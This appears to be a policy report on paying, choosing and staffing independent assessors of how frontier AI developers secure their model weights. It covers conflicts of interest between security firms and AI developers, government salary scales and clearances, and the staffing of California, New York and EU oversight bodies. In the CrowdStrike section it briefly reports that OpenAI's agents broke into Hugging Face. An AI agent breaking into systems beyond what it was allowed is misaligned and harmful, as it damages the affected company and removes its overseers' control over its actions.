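Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and for standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a friendly one. There are four obvious candidates to pay:

| Who pays | Who would normally choose | Likely bias | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Leniency, to win the next contract | None, since this is how most assessments already work |
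| The regulator | The regulator | Caution about findings that embarrass the government | Public budgets and pay scales |
| A levy on all developers | The regulator or an independent body | Little towards any one developer, though the industry may press for cheap assessments | A new law, or an agreement between competitors |
| An insurer | The insurer | Attention only to losses that the policy covers | Policies that exclude state-backed attacks |

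Who chooses the assessor probably matters more than who pays. In Gujarat, an auditor couldn't win more work by pleasing a plant, because the plant had no say in choosing its next auditor. Evidence from credit ratings is consistent with this. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

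Sarbanes-Oxley is a partial precedent for a levy. Listed companies pay most of the PCAOB's budget through a fee based on their size, and they can't withhold it from an inspector they dislike. But the levy covers only the inspectors, and each company still chooses and pays its own auditor.

A levy on frontier developers should pay for the assessments as well. If each assessment cost $5 million and five developers had one a year, the annual total would be $25 million, which is small compared with the cost of training their models. An independent body would assign the assessor from a short list. The developer could object to a firm because of a documented conflict of interest or a security concern, but couldn't propose a replacement.

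An insurer has a stronger reason than the developer to want an accurate assessment, since it loses money if the assessor is too generous. But it has little reason to pay for an assessment of attacks it won't cover, and stolen weights would mostly harm people outside the contract. A regulator doesn't have that problem. It could use its own staff, if it could recruit them, but would then have to judge their competence itself.

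Until a law creates a levy, a customer or government that wants a credible assessment can ask the developer for a contract that provides some of the levy's benefits. The developer could pay several years' fees in advance to a third party, which would release them when the assessor delivered its reports, whatever they concluded. The developer could also give up the right to dismiss the assessor except for misconduct or a breach of secrecy. The developer would still have chosen the assessor, so the customer or government should ask which other firms the developer considered and why it turned them down.

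## Ownership and business ties between security firms and AI developers

A developer looking for an assessor would probably start with the large security companies, because they have investigated more state break-ins than almost anyone else outside government. Most of these companies also have a commercial interest in at least one frontier developer. Four kinds of tie matter:

- Ownership: one company holds shares in the other, or the same parent owns both. The firm gains if the developer looks secure.
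- Cloud hosting: the firm rents out the computers on which the developer trains or runs its models. It would be checking part of its own work.
- Security services: the developer pays the firm for protection, testing or advice. The firm has a contract to lose.
- Model access: the firm buys the developer's models in bulk, or gets them before the public does. The developer has something it can take away.

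### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Google has more of these ties than anyone else. In 2022 it paid $5.4 billion for Mandiant, an incident-response firm best known for exposing state hackers. In March 2026 it completed its $32 billion purchase of Wiz, which looks for weaknesses in companies' cloud systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Wiz Joins Google Cloud as Landmark Acquisition Closes* (2026). Wiz is keeping its own brand, so buyers may not realise that Google owns it. Google also trains the Gemini models and owns a large part of Anthropic.

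Microsoft and Amazon don't own a famous incident-response firm, but both track state attackers across their clouds. Microsoft also sells a full range of security software. Both have put billions into OpenAI or Anthropic, or have agreed to, and both earn much of it back by renting them computers:

| | Stake in Anthropic | Anthropic's spending commitment | Stake in OpenAI | OpenAI's spending commitment |
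|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | At least $110 billion, 2026 to 2036 | Agreed to invest up to $50 billion | A $38 billion contract, since expanded |
| Google | 13.4% | About $121 billion, 2026 to 2033 | None known | Rents some computing; amount not public |
| Microsoft | $5 billion invested in 2025, and more at the flotation | $30 billion | About 27% | $250 billion |

The Amazon and Google figures for Anthropic come from the prospectus for its IPO on 19 November 2026, as reported in Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Microsoft's 2025 investment in Anthropic and the matching $30 billion come from IT之家's *微软Anthropic投资录得32亿美元收益，而OpenAI减记6亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's results. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* gives the terms between Microsoft and OpenAI. The entries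 on Amazon's dealings with OpenAI are the least certain because they come from a minor news site, index.vn.

Amazon and Google can't vote their Anthropic shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the non-voting class belongs mainly to "strategic business partners", while a company set up by the founders holds 50.1% of the vote on most matters. This stops Amazon from giving Anthropic orders, but Amazon still has an interest in the share price. At the IPO price, Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if fully converted into shares.

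Anthropic says in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts are hard to anticipate or mitigate. It also warns that the cloud companies could learn things about its operations that would help their own competing models.

Cloud hosting is probably the hardest tie to work around. Anthropic (2026) describes Amazon's cloud as its primary provider and training partner, and it has also contracted for computing from Google and SpaceX. Anyone judging how well Anthropic protects its weights therefore has to judge other companies' buildings, chips and staff. Amazon's engineers know its buildings better than any outsider, but they would be assessing their own employer's work. The cloud providers also resell Claude for a fee. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first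 nine months of 2026 came through their marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023, so a damaging verdict would also reduce their sales.

Microsoft is in a similar position with OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. If Microsoft assessed OpenAI, it would be judging a major source of its own revenue. Microsoft also reported net gains of $6.5 billion on its OpenAI investment in the year to June 2026. It keeps access to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032, according to eWeek's *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage Contract*. If that access includes copies of the models, a full assessment of the security of OpenAI's weights would also have to cover how Microsoft handles them.

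Other companies have smaller stakes. Broadcom, a chipmaker, owns Symantec, whose researchers track state attackers. It joined Google and Microsoft in buying Anthropic shares in the $26 billion private sale that took place alongside the flotation.

### CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and the specialists

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are the obvious alternatives to security firms owned by AI developers. Both respond to break-ins and publish research on state attackers. No frontier developer is known to own a significant part of either company, but both have commercial ties to developers.

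Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (April 2026) gave eleven launch partners access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find flaws in important software. The partners included CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Cisco, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. More than 40 other organizations also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Split equally, that would be less than $2 million each, which matters little to companies as large as the launch partners. The access is worth more to them, because a security firm is at a disadvantage if its competitors have a better model for finding flaws.

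That hold has weakened somewhat since October, when Anthropic opened a larger programme with three tiers of access. Security teams in general can apply, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

CrowdStrike was also one of the outside advisers OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In 2024, CrowdStrike and Google announced that Mandiant, which Google owns, would use CrowdStrike's software in its incident-response work. Palo Alto Networks agreed in December 2025 to move important internal systems to Google's cloud under a multibillion-dollar contract.

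Some smaller security firms specialise in AI developers. One of these, Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), tests what models can do in a cyberattack. OpenAI and Anthropic both cited its work in safety reports in 2025. Its co-founder Dan Lahav co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on model weights, so the firm understands the SL scale better than most. But frontier developers are its main market. In 2025 it raised $80 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Sequoia, which had also invested in OpenAI. A shared investor is a weaker tie than a direct stake, and most ownership rules would ignore it, but a buyer should know about it.

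Volexity, a small American incident-response firm, has investigated break-ins by state hackers for years and has no known stake in or contract with a frontier developer. In January 2021 it spotted attackers using unpublished flaws in Microsoft's email servers, and Microsoft later blamed a group backed by China. In 2024 it described how Russian hackers got into a client's network by breaking into a nearby organization and connecting to the client's Wi-Fi from there.

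Security firms rarely name their clients, so "none known" is weak evidence that any of these companies has no ties to AI developers. A buyer has to ask the firm directly and get the answer in writing.

### Why a buyer might want these firms anyway

Large security firms can make a good case for themselves because they see far more state intrusions than small independent firms do. An expert with a conflict of interest may well produce a more accurate report, even if it is somewhat biased towards the developer, than an independent firm that doesn't know what a foreign intelligence service can do.

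Security firms also risk their reputations when they assess AI developers. CrowdStrike depends on the trust of thousands of customers, and its whole business would suffer if it vouched for a developer's defences and a state then stole the model weights. That loss would be far larger than the fee for one assessment.

Owners can go further and argue that their financial interest makes them stricter judges. Amazon, with $161 billion at stake in Anthropic, could argue that no other outsider has a stronger reason to want Anthropic's weights safe, and that it would be foolish to let Anthropic overestimate its own security.

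The argument about experience is largely right, but it is a reason to ask these firms for information, which they can provide without also judging a developer's security. The reputation argument is weaker than it looks because it holds only if mistakes come to light, and most state attacks probably stay secret. A thief who copies the weights has good reason to keep quiet, so an assessor could be wrong for years without losing a customer. Concern for its reputation also did not prevent Arthur Andersen's failures in auditing Enron.

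As a shareholder in Anthropic, Amazon has reason to want a rigorous private review of the company's security and a reassuring published one. A 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Amazon about $1.6 billion on paper, more than 300 times the price of a $5 million assessment. An owner's private review could therefore be very good evidence, if the owner were willing to share it.

### Grading an owner, a rival or a customer

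Each relationship creates a different conflict of interest. A Mandiant team assessing Gemini would be reporting on its own employer, Google, while a team assessing Anthropic would be reporting on one of Google's most valuable investments. Consultants with no direct stake in Anthropic may still have an indirect one, because Google pays many of its employees partly in shares of its parent company, Alphabet, which has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on Anthropic.

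If Google's team assessed OpenAI, it would be examining a competitor and would probably be biased towards harshness, but OpenAI would worry more about revealing its secrets. An assessor needs to see how the developer trains its models, where it keeps them and who can reach them, which is much of what the developer is trying to protect. OpenAI would be giving Google the kind of algorithmic insight that RAND's extended scale treats as worth guarding in its own right. A promise of confidentiality probably wouldn't make up for that, and a developer that did agree would probably restrict the team so tightly that its findings meant little.

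AI developers are also starting to compete with ordinary security firms. In February 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, its first product made specifically for security, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic’s Claude Mythos And ‘Project Glasswing’*. When news of Mythos leaked the following month, shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and five other security companies fell 5% to 11% as investors worried that AI models would replace these companies' products, Fortune (2026) reported.

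CrowdStrike is both a partner and a competitor of Anthropic. It might judge Anthropic leniently to keep its access to new models, or make Anthropic look careless to win back nervous customers. Readers can adjust for an assessor's bias only if they know its direction.

The bias towards a paying customer is the best documented of the three. In Gujarat, auditors were biased because the plants they audited chose and paid them, and a ban on ownership would not have changed that.

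### Eight firms and three developers

Two tests show how quickly these ties reduce the number of eligible assessors. The ownership test bars a firm from assessing a developer if the two are the same company, or if either owns shares in the other or has agreed to buy them. Like the SEC's rule on direct shareholdings by auditors, it applies to holdings of any size. The customer test also bars firms that sell to the developer, buy from it on a large scale or get early access to its models. An ordinary subscription to an AI model doesn't count, since nearly every security firm now has one.

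| Firm | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Mandiant, Wiz) | Fails customer test: rents it computing | Fails ownership test: 13.4% stake | Fails ownership test: same company |
| Microsoft | Fails ownership test: about 27% stake | Fails ownership test: shareholder | Passes both, but is a rival |
| Amazon | Fails ownership test: agreed to invest | Fails ownership test: 14.6% stake | Passes both, but is a rival |
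| Broadcom (Symantec) | Fails customer test: designs chips for it | Fails ownership test: shareholder | Fails customer test: helps make its AI chips |
| CrowdStrike | Fails customer test: advised it in 2026 | Fails customer test: early access | Fails customer test: supplies Mandiant |
| Palo Alto Networks | Passes both | Fails customer test: early access | Fails customer test: large cloud contract |
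| Irregular | Fails customer test: tests its models | Fails customer test: tests its models | Fails customer test: probable customer |
| Volexity | Passes both | Passes both | Passes both |

The ownership test removes only seven of the 24 pairings of assessor and developer, leaving six possible assessors for OpenAI, four for Anthropic and seven for Google. These counts overstate the choice, because they include Google as an assessor of OpenAI, and Microsoft and Amazon as assessors of Google.

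The customer test removes another eleven pairings, leaving six: OpenAI with Palo Alto Networks and Volexity, Anthropic with Volexity, and Google with Microsoft, Amazon and Volexity. Excluding Microsoft and Amazon as Google's rivals leaves four, three of which involve Volexity.

Even these four may not qualify. Palo Alto Networks is large enough that it may well have an unannounced contract with OpenAI. And if a developer paid Volexity directly for an assessment, the developer would become its customer, so the test, read literally, would bar Volexity from ever doing a second one. Either the test has to exempt assessment fees, or someone other than the developer has to pay them.

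Volexity's public work shows first-hand knowledge of how state attackers get into networks and stay hidden, which is useful for designing a threat-led test and judging whether a developer would notice an intruder. The work shows much less knowledge of tampered chips, shielded rooms or recruited employees, which an SL4 or SL5 claim also depends on. One small firm also couldn't cover three developers, especially if each insisted on a team that had never worked for the other two.

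Eight firms is a small sample. A longer list would include more firms like Volexity but also more like Irregular, because companies that learn a lot about frontier developers' systems usually do so by working for them.

### A rule that leaves enough assessors

The customer test is too strict to use as it stands. A more workable rule would keep the ownership test and bar companies that train competing frontier models, but let firms with other business ties assess a developer if they did not assess their own work and disclosed their fees.

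Under that rule, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Irregular and Volexity could all be candidates to assess both OpenAI and Anthropic, although CrowdStrike could not assess anything it had advised OpenAI on. The same four could be candidates for Google, with similar limits on CrowdStrike's work for Mandiant. Four candidates are enough for an outside body to choose from. As a condition of early access, the developer should also commit in advance to continuing it for a fixed period, whatever the result of the assessment.

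Google, Microsoft and Amazon could still contribute intelligence about state attackers. As in the EU's tests for banks, a separate team could provide it. Microsoft, for example, could brief an assessor on a state group's recent methods without having any say in the verdict. The assessor should get briefings from at least two of the three companies, since one could leave out a method that its own data centres can't stop. Hosts should also have to answer the assessor's questions about their buildings and hardware. The developer is best placed to require this because it can write the duty into its next cloud contract.

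Any declaration of ties should be dated. In 2026, Amazon agreed to invest in OpenAI, Google completed its purchase of Wiz, Anthropic gave early access to several security firms, and Broadcom became an Anthropic shareholder. A conflict check done that January would have missed all four, so the assessor should sign one declaration when it accepts the work and another when it delivers the report.

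## Pay: government scales, security clearances and AI company salaries

An oversight body that wants assessors without ties to AI developers has to compete with those developers for staff. The comparison below uses one job, a senior security engineer with at least five years' experience of state attackers. Anthropic advertises a nearly identical job, *Security Engineer*, in its threat-intelligence team. It requires five or more years at an organization facing sophisticated attackers and detailed knowledge of how particular attackers work.

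| Employer | Nearest post or grade | Yearly pay | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Threat-intelligence security engineer | $320,000–405,000, plus stock | Anyone who can get a visa, which Anthropic usually sponsors |
| US federal government | GS-15, Washington | $169,279–197,200 | Almost only US citizens |
| US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | Senior principal specialist, Washington | About $188,000–236,000 | US citizens and nationals who can get a clearance |
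| Defense contractors and agencies | Cleared IT staff with ten or more years' experience | $147,300 on average | Clearance holders |
| California | Top technical specialist grade | Roughly $110,000–155,000 | Anyone with the right to work |
| New York | Senior technical and managerial grades | Roughly $110,000–170,000 | Anyone with the right to work, for most posts |
| EU AI Office | Advertised posts | $55,000–120,000, lightly taxed | EU citizens |
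| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber researcher or engineer | £65,000–145,000 (about $88,000–196,000) | Nearly all nationalities, for many technical posts |

### Government and contractor pay

Most US federal employees are on the General Schedule (GS), which has 15 grades of ten steps each. According to the Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* (2026), a GS-15 employee in Washington reaches the pay cap of $197,200 at step 6, so the last four steps bring no raise. Without the cap, step 10 would pay about $220,000. Some senior technical posts are on a separate scale, which, according to the Federal Register, pays up to $228,000 at agencies with a certified appraisal system and $209,600 elsewhere.

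DHS, the parent department of CISA, has a special pay system for cyber staff. DHS's *Data Science* (2026), a vacancy notice for data specialists, lists a normal starting salary of $170,600 to $214,500 at the top technical level, with a 10% supplement in Washington. DHS's *Career Tracks* gives the same overall range for all technical staff and allows higher salaries for widely recognised experts. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, DHS can pay up to the Vice President's salary, roughly $290,000. The limit rises to 150% of a cabinet secretary's salary, or $379,650 in 2026, if the Secretary or a delegate approves a person by name.

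Defense contractors pay less than their reputation suggests. *The 2026 Security Clearance Compensation Report* (ClearanceJobs, 2026), a survey by a recruitment site, found that contractors averaged $129,264 and government employees $124,404 across all occupations. Someone who has planned intrusions for the NSA can probably earn well above the average, but even managers of cleared IT staff averaged $168,028.

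California and New York can pay more than the table shows if they make someone an executive or a special appointee. But they have few such posts and usually give them to people who run departments. A specialist who only wants to examine networks doesn't fit easily into either state's pay scale.

The EU has two main pay scales, one for permanent officials and a lower one for contract agents, and the AI Office hires many of its technical specialists as contract agents. An experienced official at grade AD 9 has a basic salary of roughly €120,000. The advertised range in the table comes from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (autumn 2025). EU staff pay an EU tax on their salaries, in bands from 8% to 45%, instead of national income tax, and many who move from abroad get a 16% allowance. These benefits narrow the gap with AI company salaries but don't close it. If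 an EU employee keeps 75% of a salary and an American engineer keeps 60%, $120,000 in Brussels leaves the same take-home pay as $150,000 in San Francisco.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, pays more than the EU by adding a "technical talent allowance" to the normal civil service salary. AISI tells applicants to treat the allowance as ordinary pay. A specialist at the top of the range in the AISI vacancy *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* earns almost exactly as much as a US federal employee at the GS-15 cap.

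### How a clearance works

To get an American security clearance, a person needs a federal agency, or a contractor that already has clearance for its premises, to sponsor them for a job that needs classified information. The candidate fills in a long questionnaire about jobs, homes, money, drugs and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers, an official decides, and some intelligence posts also require a polygraph test. *Security Clearance Guide 2026*, a recruiter's guide by Jones, gives a range of 90 to 365 days for the whole process, with the longest waits for the highest levels.

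The main clearance levels are Secret and Top Secret. Most of the relevant tradecraft is further restricted as sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which the government divides into separate programmes. Even someone with a Top Secret clearance needs separate approval to read about each programme.

People lose access to classified information when they leave the job that required it. If a new employer sponsors them within two years, the government can usually reactivate their clearance without a full new investigation. After two years, they generally need a new one. The estimate of about 150 suitable Americans covers people who left government in the past five years. If they left at an even rate and none kept a clearance through another job, about 90 of them would need a new investigation.

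California can't grant its staff federal security clearances, but a 2010 executive order lets federal agencies sponsor state officials for them, normally only up to Secret, with higher access decided case by case. California's Government Operations Agency would need a federal agency to agree that its staff needed the information, and would also need a secure place to read and store it. A private assessor working for the state would find this harder still, because the federal government normally clears a contractor's premises only if the contractor has classified federal work, and a contract with California doesn't qualify.

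A former NSA officer who joins a state regulator may therefore lose access to classified information within days, and lose the easy way to regain it within two years. The regulator would still have the officer's judgment and memory, but the officer couldn't read new intelligence.

Foreign nationals face a firmer barrier. The United States gives full clearances only to its citizens and occasionally grants others limited access. In Britain, AISI tells applicants that the two lower vetting levels usually require at least two years of recent residence, while the highest, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten. An engineer who moved to London in 2022 could already meet the two-year requirement but would have to wait until 2032 to meet the ten-year one. The EU relies on each member state to vet its own nationals. The Commission must also hire EU citizens for staff jobs, so an American who knows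 the NSA's methods couldn't take one at the AI Office.

### What a clearance is worth

Pay rises steeply with the level of clearance in the ClearanceJobs survey:

| Clearance | Average total pay in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Defense Department Secret | $107,439 |
| Defense Department Top Secret | $126,839 |
| Defense Department Top Secret with SCI | $139,261 |
| Intelligence agency (CIA, FBI, NSA) | $165,063 |

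People with SCI access earned about $32,000 more than people with a Secret clearance, and people with a lifestyle or full-scope polygraph earned about $31,000 more than people without a current polygraph. These differences overlap, so they can't be added together.

The clearance itself probably accounts for only part of the difference. Higher clearances go with more experience and more technical jobs, and many of those jobs are around Washington, where ClearanceJobs found that cleared workers earn about $20,000 more than elsewhere. The survey didn't adjust for any of this, and it had no comparison group of similar people who had never held a clearance. The closest group was people who no longer worked in cleared jobs, who averaged $98,054, but they may have changed occupation too.

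ClearanceJobs recruited volunteers for the survey through its own pages and messages. It kept 11,533 of 27,963 responses and excluded anyone earning more than $400,000. That cutoff would exclude an engineer at the top of Anthropic's range and many people with large stock grants. The survey is a fair guide to what the defense industry pays ordinary staff, but it can't show what AI developers pay former intelligence officers.

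Anthropic's vacancies show no obvious premium for a clearance. One copy of an Anthropic advertisement for a threat-intelligence job lists a Top Secret clearance as an advantage, and the job pays $300,000 to $320,000, less than the vacancy in the first table. The jobs differ, so this is weak evidence. Still, it makes sense that a developer would pay for knowledge of attackers and care less about access to new secrets, which it usually can't use.

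Security clearances aren't scarce. About 3.7 million Americans held one in 2023, about 1.26 million of them at Top Secret, according to official figures that Jones cites. A regulator that pays extra for every clearance will mostly pay it to people who have never fought a state attacker.

### The gap over four years

For a cyber research job, Anthropic offers a base salary of $300,000 to $405,000 plus an unstated amount of equity. According to Transformer, technical workers at top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages, though security engineers probably get less than leading researchers. The calculation therefore uses three guesses for the equity. It compares an Anthropic base salary of $362,500 with a federal salary at the $197,200 cap, assuming no raises on either side.

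| Assumed stock per year | Anthropic, four years | Federal government, four years | Gap | Federal pay that would close half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,450,000 | $788,800 | $661,200 | $279,850 a year |
| $200,000 | $2,250,000 | $788,800 | $1,461,200 | $379,850 a year |
| $400,000 | $3,050,000 | $788,800 | $2,261,200 | $479,850 a year |

The middle row is the most plausible for a senior engineer. The offer it requires happens to be only $200 above the most that DHS can pay anyone. DHS therefore already has the legal power to close about half the gap, if the Secretary approves each person by name.

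A state would find it harder to close the gap with AI company salaries. To close half of it, California would have to raise a $150,000 salary to about $356,000, far more than the governor earns. No agency head would want to defend that salary to the legislature, even for the best assessor in the state.

The figures leave out some things that favour government, though these don't come close to closing the gap. A federal pension and related contributions might be worth another 20% of salary, or about $160,000 over four years, before subtracting whatever Anthropic contributes. Stock is also risky, so a cautious applicant with a family should probably count it at less than face value. If the price halved the day after the grant, the middle row's $800,000 of stock would be worth $400,000, and if it doubled, $1.6 million.

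### Does pay decide who comes?

In the ClearanceJobs survey, 64% of respondents chose higher pay as something that would make them happier at work, about twice as many as chose remote work, the next most popular answer. Respondents who didn't expect to change jobs in the next year also earned about $9,000 more than those who thought a change very likely. According to FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*, the DHS inspector general listed the pay gap with private companies among the reasons the department struggles to hire cyber and AI specialists, in a review of its management problems.

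But people also accept large pay cuts. Survey respondents who worked for the NSA earned an average of $152,554, less than half the bottom of Anthropic's advertised range, and some of them, though not all, could surely get a job there. Higher pay made up only 15% of the reasons given for leaving cleared work altogether, compared with 25% for retirement. A quarter of all respondents wanted more meaningful work, which a job examining the defences of the most valuable AI models could plausibly offer.

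AISI is the most encouraging case. It hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that its founders had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. The EU AI Office had a law to enforce and some good recruits, but hiring took months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, said candidates took other jobs while they waited. At least two of the office's staff moved to AISI in 2025.

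AISI has the advantage in speed, mission and pay, and it can recruit far beyond its own country's citizens. All four help it recruit, so the comparison can't separate their effects or show that speed and mission matter more than money. AISI also mostly recruited AI researchers, whose other job options differ from those of a former NSA operator.

The DHS pay system is a better test of whether money alone attracts staff. DHS expected about 2,000 hires when it launched the system in 2021, but it got only several hundred, FEDagent reports. Applicants take two online tests of working style, then a supervised technical exam, and then wait for a résumé review, interviews and a background investigation. The inspector general blamed inconsistent hiring and complicated clearance rules as well as pay.

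Even so, the system never offered most applicants much. A senior principal at the top of the normal Washington range would earn about $944,000 over four years, plus a hiring payment of up to $47,000 if the limit on total yearly pay allowed it. That closes only about a seventh of the middle gap. The system's failure shows that a modest raise can't make up for slow hiring, but it doesn't show whether $380,000 could.

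High pay doesn't fill every vacancy quickly. Anthropic first published its job advertisement *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026) in February and was still updating it in August. It may have been using the advertisement to hire several people, but a regulator shouldn't assume that matching a developer's salary would attract many applicants.

For a regulator with a fixed budget, the cheapest way to improve recruitment is probably to hire faster. It could make conditional offers within a month and start people on unclassified work while investigators check them. It could also drop nationality rules for posts that don't need access to secrets. A Canadian hardware engineer, for example, could examine a developer's chips without seeing American intelligence reports. Pay matters most for the few people who know how top-tier state attackers work, because they have the best alternatives.

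### Special scales and fees

A special scale works only if the agency limits it to people with the scarce skill. CISA didn't do this with its retention payments. They add 10% to the pay of whole groups and 20% to 25% for individuals with unusual skills, according to MeriTalk, and cost more than $138 million from 2020 to 2024. FEDmanager's *Money Meant to Retain Top Cyber Talent Was Misused by CISA* reports that the inspector general found at least 240 support staff who had received $21,000 to $25,000 a year without qualifying. CISA also hadn't kept proper records of who was getting the money.

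Geller's *CISA audit sparks debate about cybersecurity pay incentives* reports that CISA's staff thought the audit lacked context and could become an excuse to end a vital programme. Their worry was reasonable, and a body that pays assessors double the normal rate should expect the same kind of attack. It can protect itself by publishing how assessors qualify for the higher scale, how many are on it and the total cost. For knowledge of state attackers, assessors could qualify by passing the secret tradecraft exam that an accreditation scheme needs anyway.

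Fees from developers would solve the budget problem fairly easily. Twenty assessors at $380,000 each would cost $7.6 million a year in salaries, or about $1.5 million for each of five developers. But if the law caps salaries at $197,200, an agency with plenty of money still can't offer $380,000, so the legislature has to pass both the fee and an exemption from the cap.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, charges those banks for its costs and sets its own pay outside the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale. Staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board aren't federal employees. California would need new legislation to copy either model, because the law limits fees for its new register of AI auditors to the cost of running the register.

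A regulator can also avoid the pay scale by hiring experts by the day. At 220 working days a year, $380,000 is about $1,730 a day. Six people working for twelve weeks would cost about $620,000, and the regulator wouldn't have to create any highly paid posts. This suits a body that assesses one or two developers a year. But day-rate experts earn the rest of their income elsewhere, often from the companies that an assessor should have no ties to.

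### Fixed terms and waiting periods

Short fixed terms suit this work better than they suit most government jobs, because knowledge of intrusion methods goes out of date quickly. They may also attract people who would accept lower pay for two years but not for ten. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, used a two-year term in 2026 for an offensive-security post that required vetting and paid £70,179 to £85,000.

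If a security clearance takes a year, an assessor on a two-year contract can't read the intelligence for half the job. Three or four years is probably the better length for posts that need a new clearance, with two-year terms for people who already have one. Recruits from AI developers can also lose stock. Companies usually release a grant in stages over about four years, so an engineer with an $800,000 grant who leaves halfway through gives up $400,000.

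A waiting period before joining a developer reduces what an assessor's job is worth. An assessor who could join a developer for $562,500 a year in salary and stock, but must first wait a year while earning $200,000 elsewhere, loses $362,500. Spread over a two-year term, the loss is about $181,000 per year of service, nearly all of a capped federal salary. Over a four-year term, it is about $91,000 per year.

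A short term and a long wait before joining a developer are a bad combination, because the short term attracts people who plan to move on and the wait penalises them for moving. Some would come anyway because they never wanted to work for a developer, and they may be the most independent assessors available. But if the rule put off half of the estimated 150 suitable Americans, 75 would remain, and strict rotation among five developers could require 60 of them.

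Nobody appears to have measured how many security specialists such a rule would deter, so a regulator should start with a narrow one. The federal rule for bank examiners is a useful model. A senior examiner who oversaw a particular bank for at least two months during their last year in government can't take a job there for a year, but can join a bank that someone else examined. Under a similar rule for AI, an assessor who had worked only on Anthropic could join OpenAI immediately. The rule would still severely restrict anyone who had assessed all five developers in their final year, which is a reason to assign each assessor to only one or two.

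The regulator could also pay people while they wait. If the assessor in the example received another year's salary of $197,200 and could still take work outside the frontier developers, waiting would cost them about $165,000 instead of $362,500. For ten departures a year, the regulator would pay about $2 million. A levy on developers could easily cover this, and they would have little reason to object, since the waiting period is needed because they hire assessors.

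## Staff and security knowledge at the California, New York and EU oversight bodies

California, New York and the EU all require frontier developers to report on their safety and security. Each has had to staff a public oversight body to receive the reports, check them or enforce the requirements. The three have disclosed roughly 120 posts for this work, filled or proposed, about 110 of them in Brussels. None of the leaders they have named has a public record of working for an intelligence service or defending a network against one.

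### California

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) collects the reports that developers must file under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and the state's Attorney General enforces the act in court.

Most of Cal OES's work concerns fires, floods, earthquakes and the emergency telephone system. Christina Curry, its acting director in March 2026, is a career emergency manager. The agency's California Cybersecurity Integration Center runs the online portal for SB 53 reports, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Developers and members of the public can use the portal to report critical safety incidents. It also receives the summaries that large developers must send, normally every three months, of any assessment of whether their own use of their models could lead to a catastrophe.

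The governor proposed two posts and $618,000 a year for this work from July 2026, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Five developers would send about 20 summaries a year. Two people could read them all but would have little time to check whether they were accurate.

The Attorney General's Department of Justice would get eight posts for SB 53, at $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million a year afterwards. There is no published breakdown of how many would be lawyers and how many engineers. In March, the Senate subcommittee's staff recommended leaving all these requests open, so the numbers in the final budget may differ.

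The Cybersecurity Integration Center would get two more posts, with $717,000 in the first year and $463,000 in the second, to write a guide to collaborating on AI and cybersecurity. The center is probably the most likely place in California's government to find someone who has seen a state attacker at work, because it helps defend public networks that foreign services attack. Cal OES also oversees the State Threat Assessment System, which shares intelligence about threats with police and federal agencies, so some of its staff may hold clearances. But SB 53 doesn't make the center responsible for judging how well developers protect their weights.

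The Government Operations Agency must decide which assessors to recognize under SB 813, but it appears to have published no staffing plan for this work. It once estimated the cost of California's register of AI auditors at $5 million to $10 million a year. At the $275,000 to $309,000 per post that the governor proposed for SB 53, that would pay for about 16 to 36 people if the agency spent nothing on computers or contractors.

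The money may also come too late. Governor Newsom signed both laws in September 2026, after the budget year had started, and the next budget year starts in July 2027. The agency must publish its criteria for assessors two months before that. Unless it gets money early, its existing staff will have to write the criteria. They can get help from the state's Department of Technology, which is part of the agency and has staff who secure ordinary government networks.

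### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) office registers large developers, collects their reports and can write detailed rules. A unit under the Attorney General leads enforcement.

DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that its first full-time hire, in September 2026, was Marc Gilman as deputy director. Gilman is a technology lawyer who was head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham University. This background is good preparation for registering companies and writing rules, but not for judging whether a network would keep out a foreign intelligence service.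 When the governor announced his appointment, registration was due to start in about six weeks and enforcement in a little over three months.

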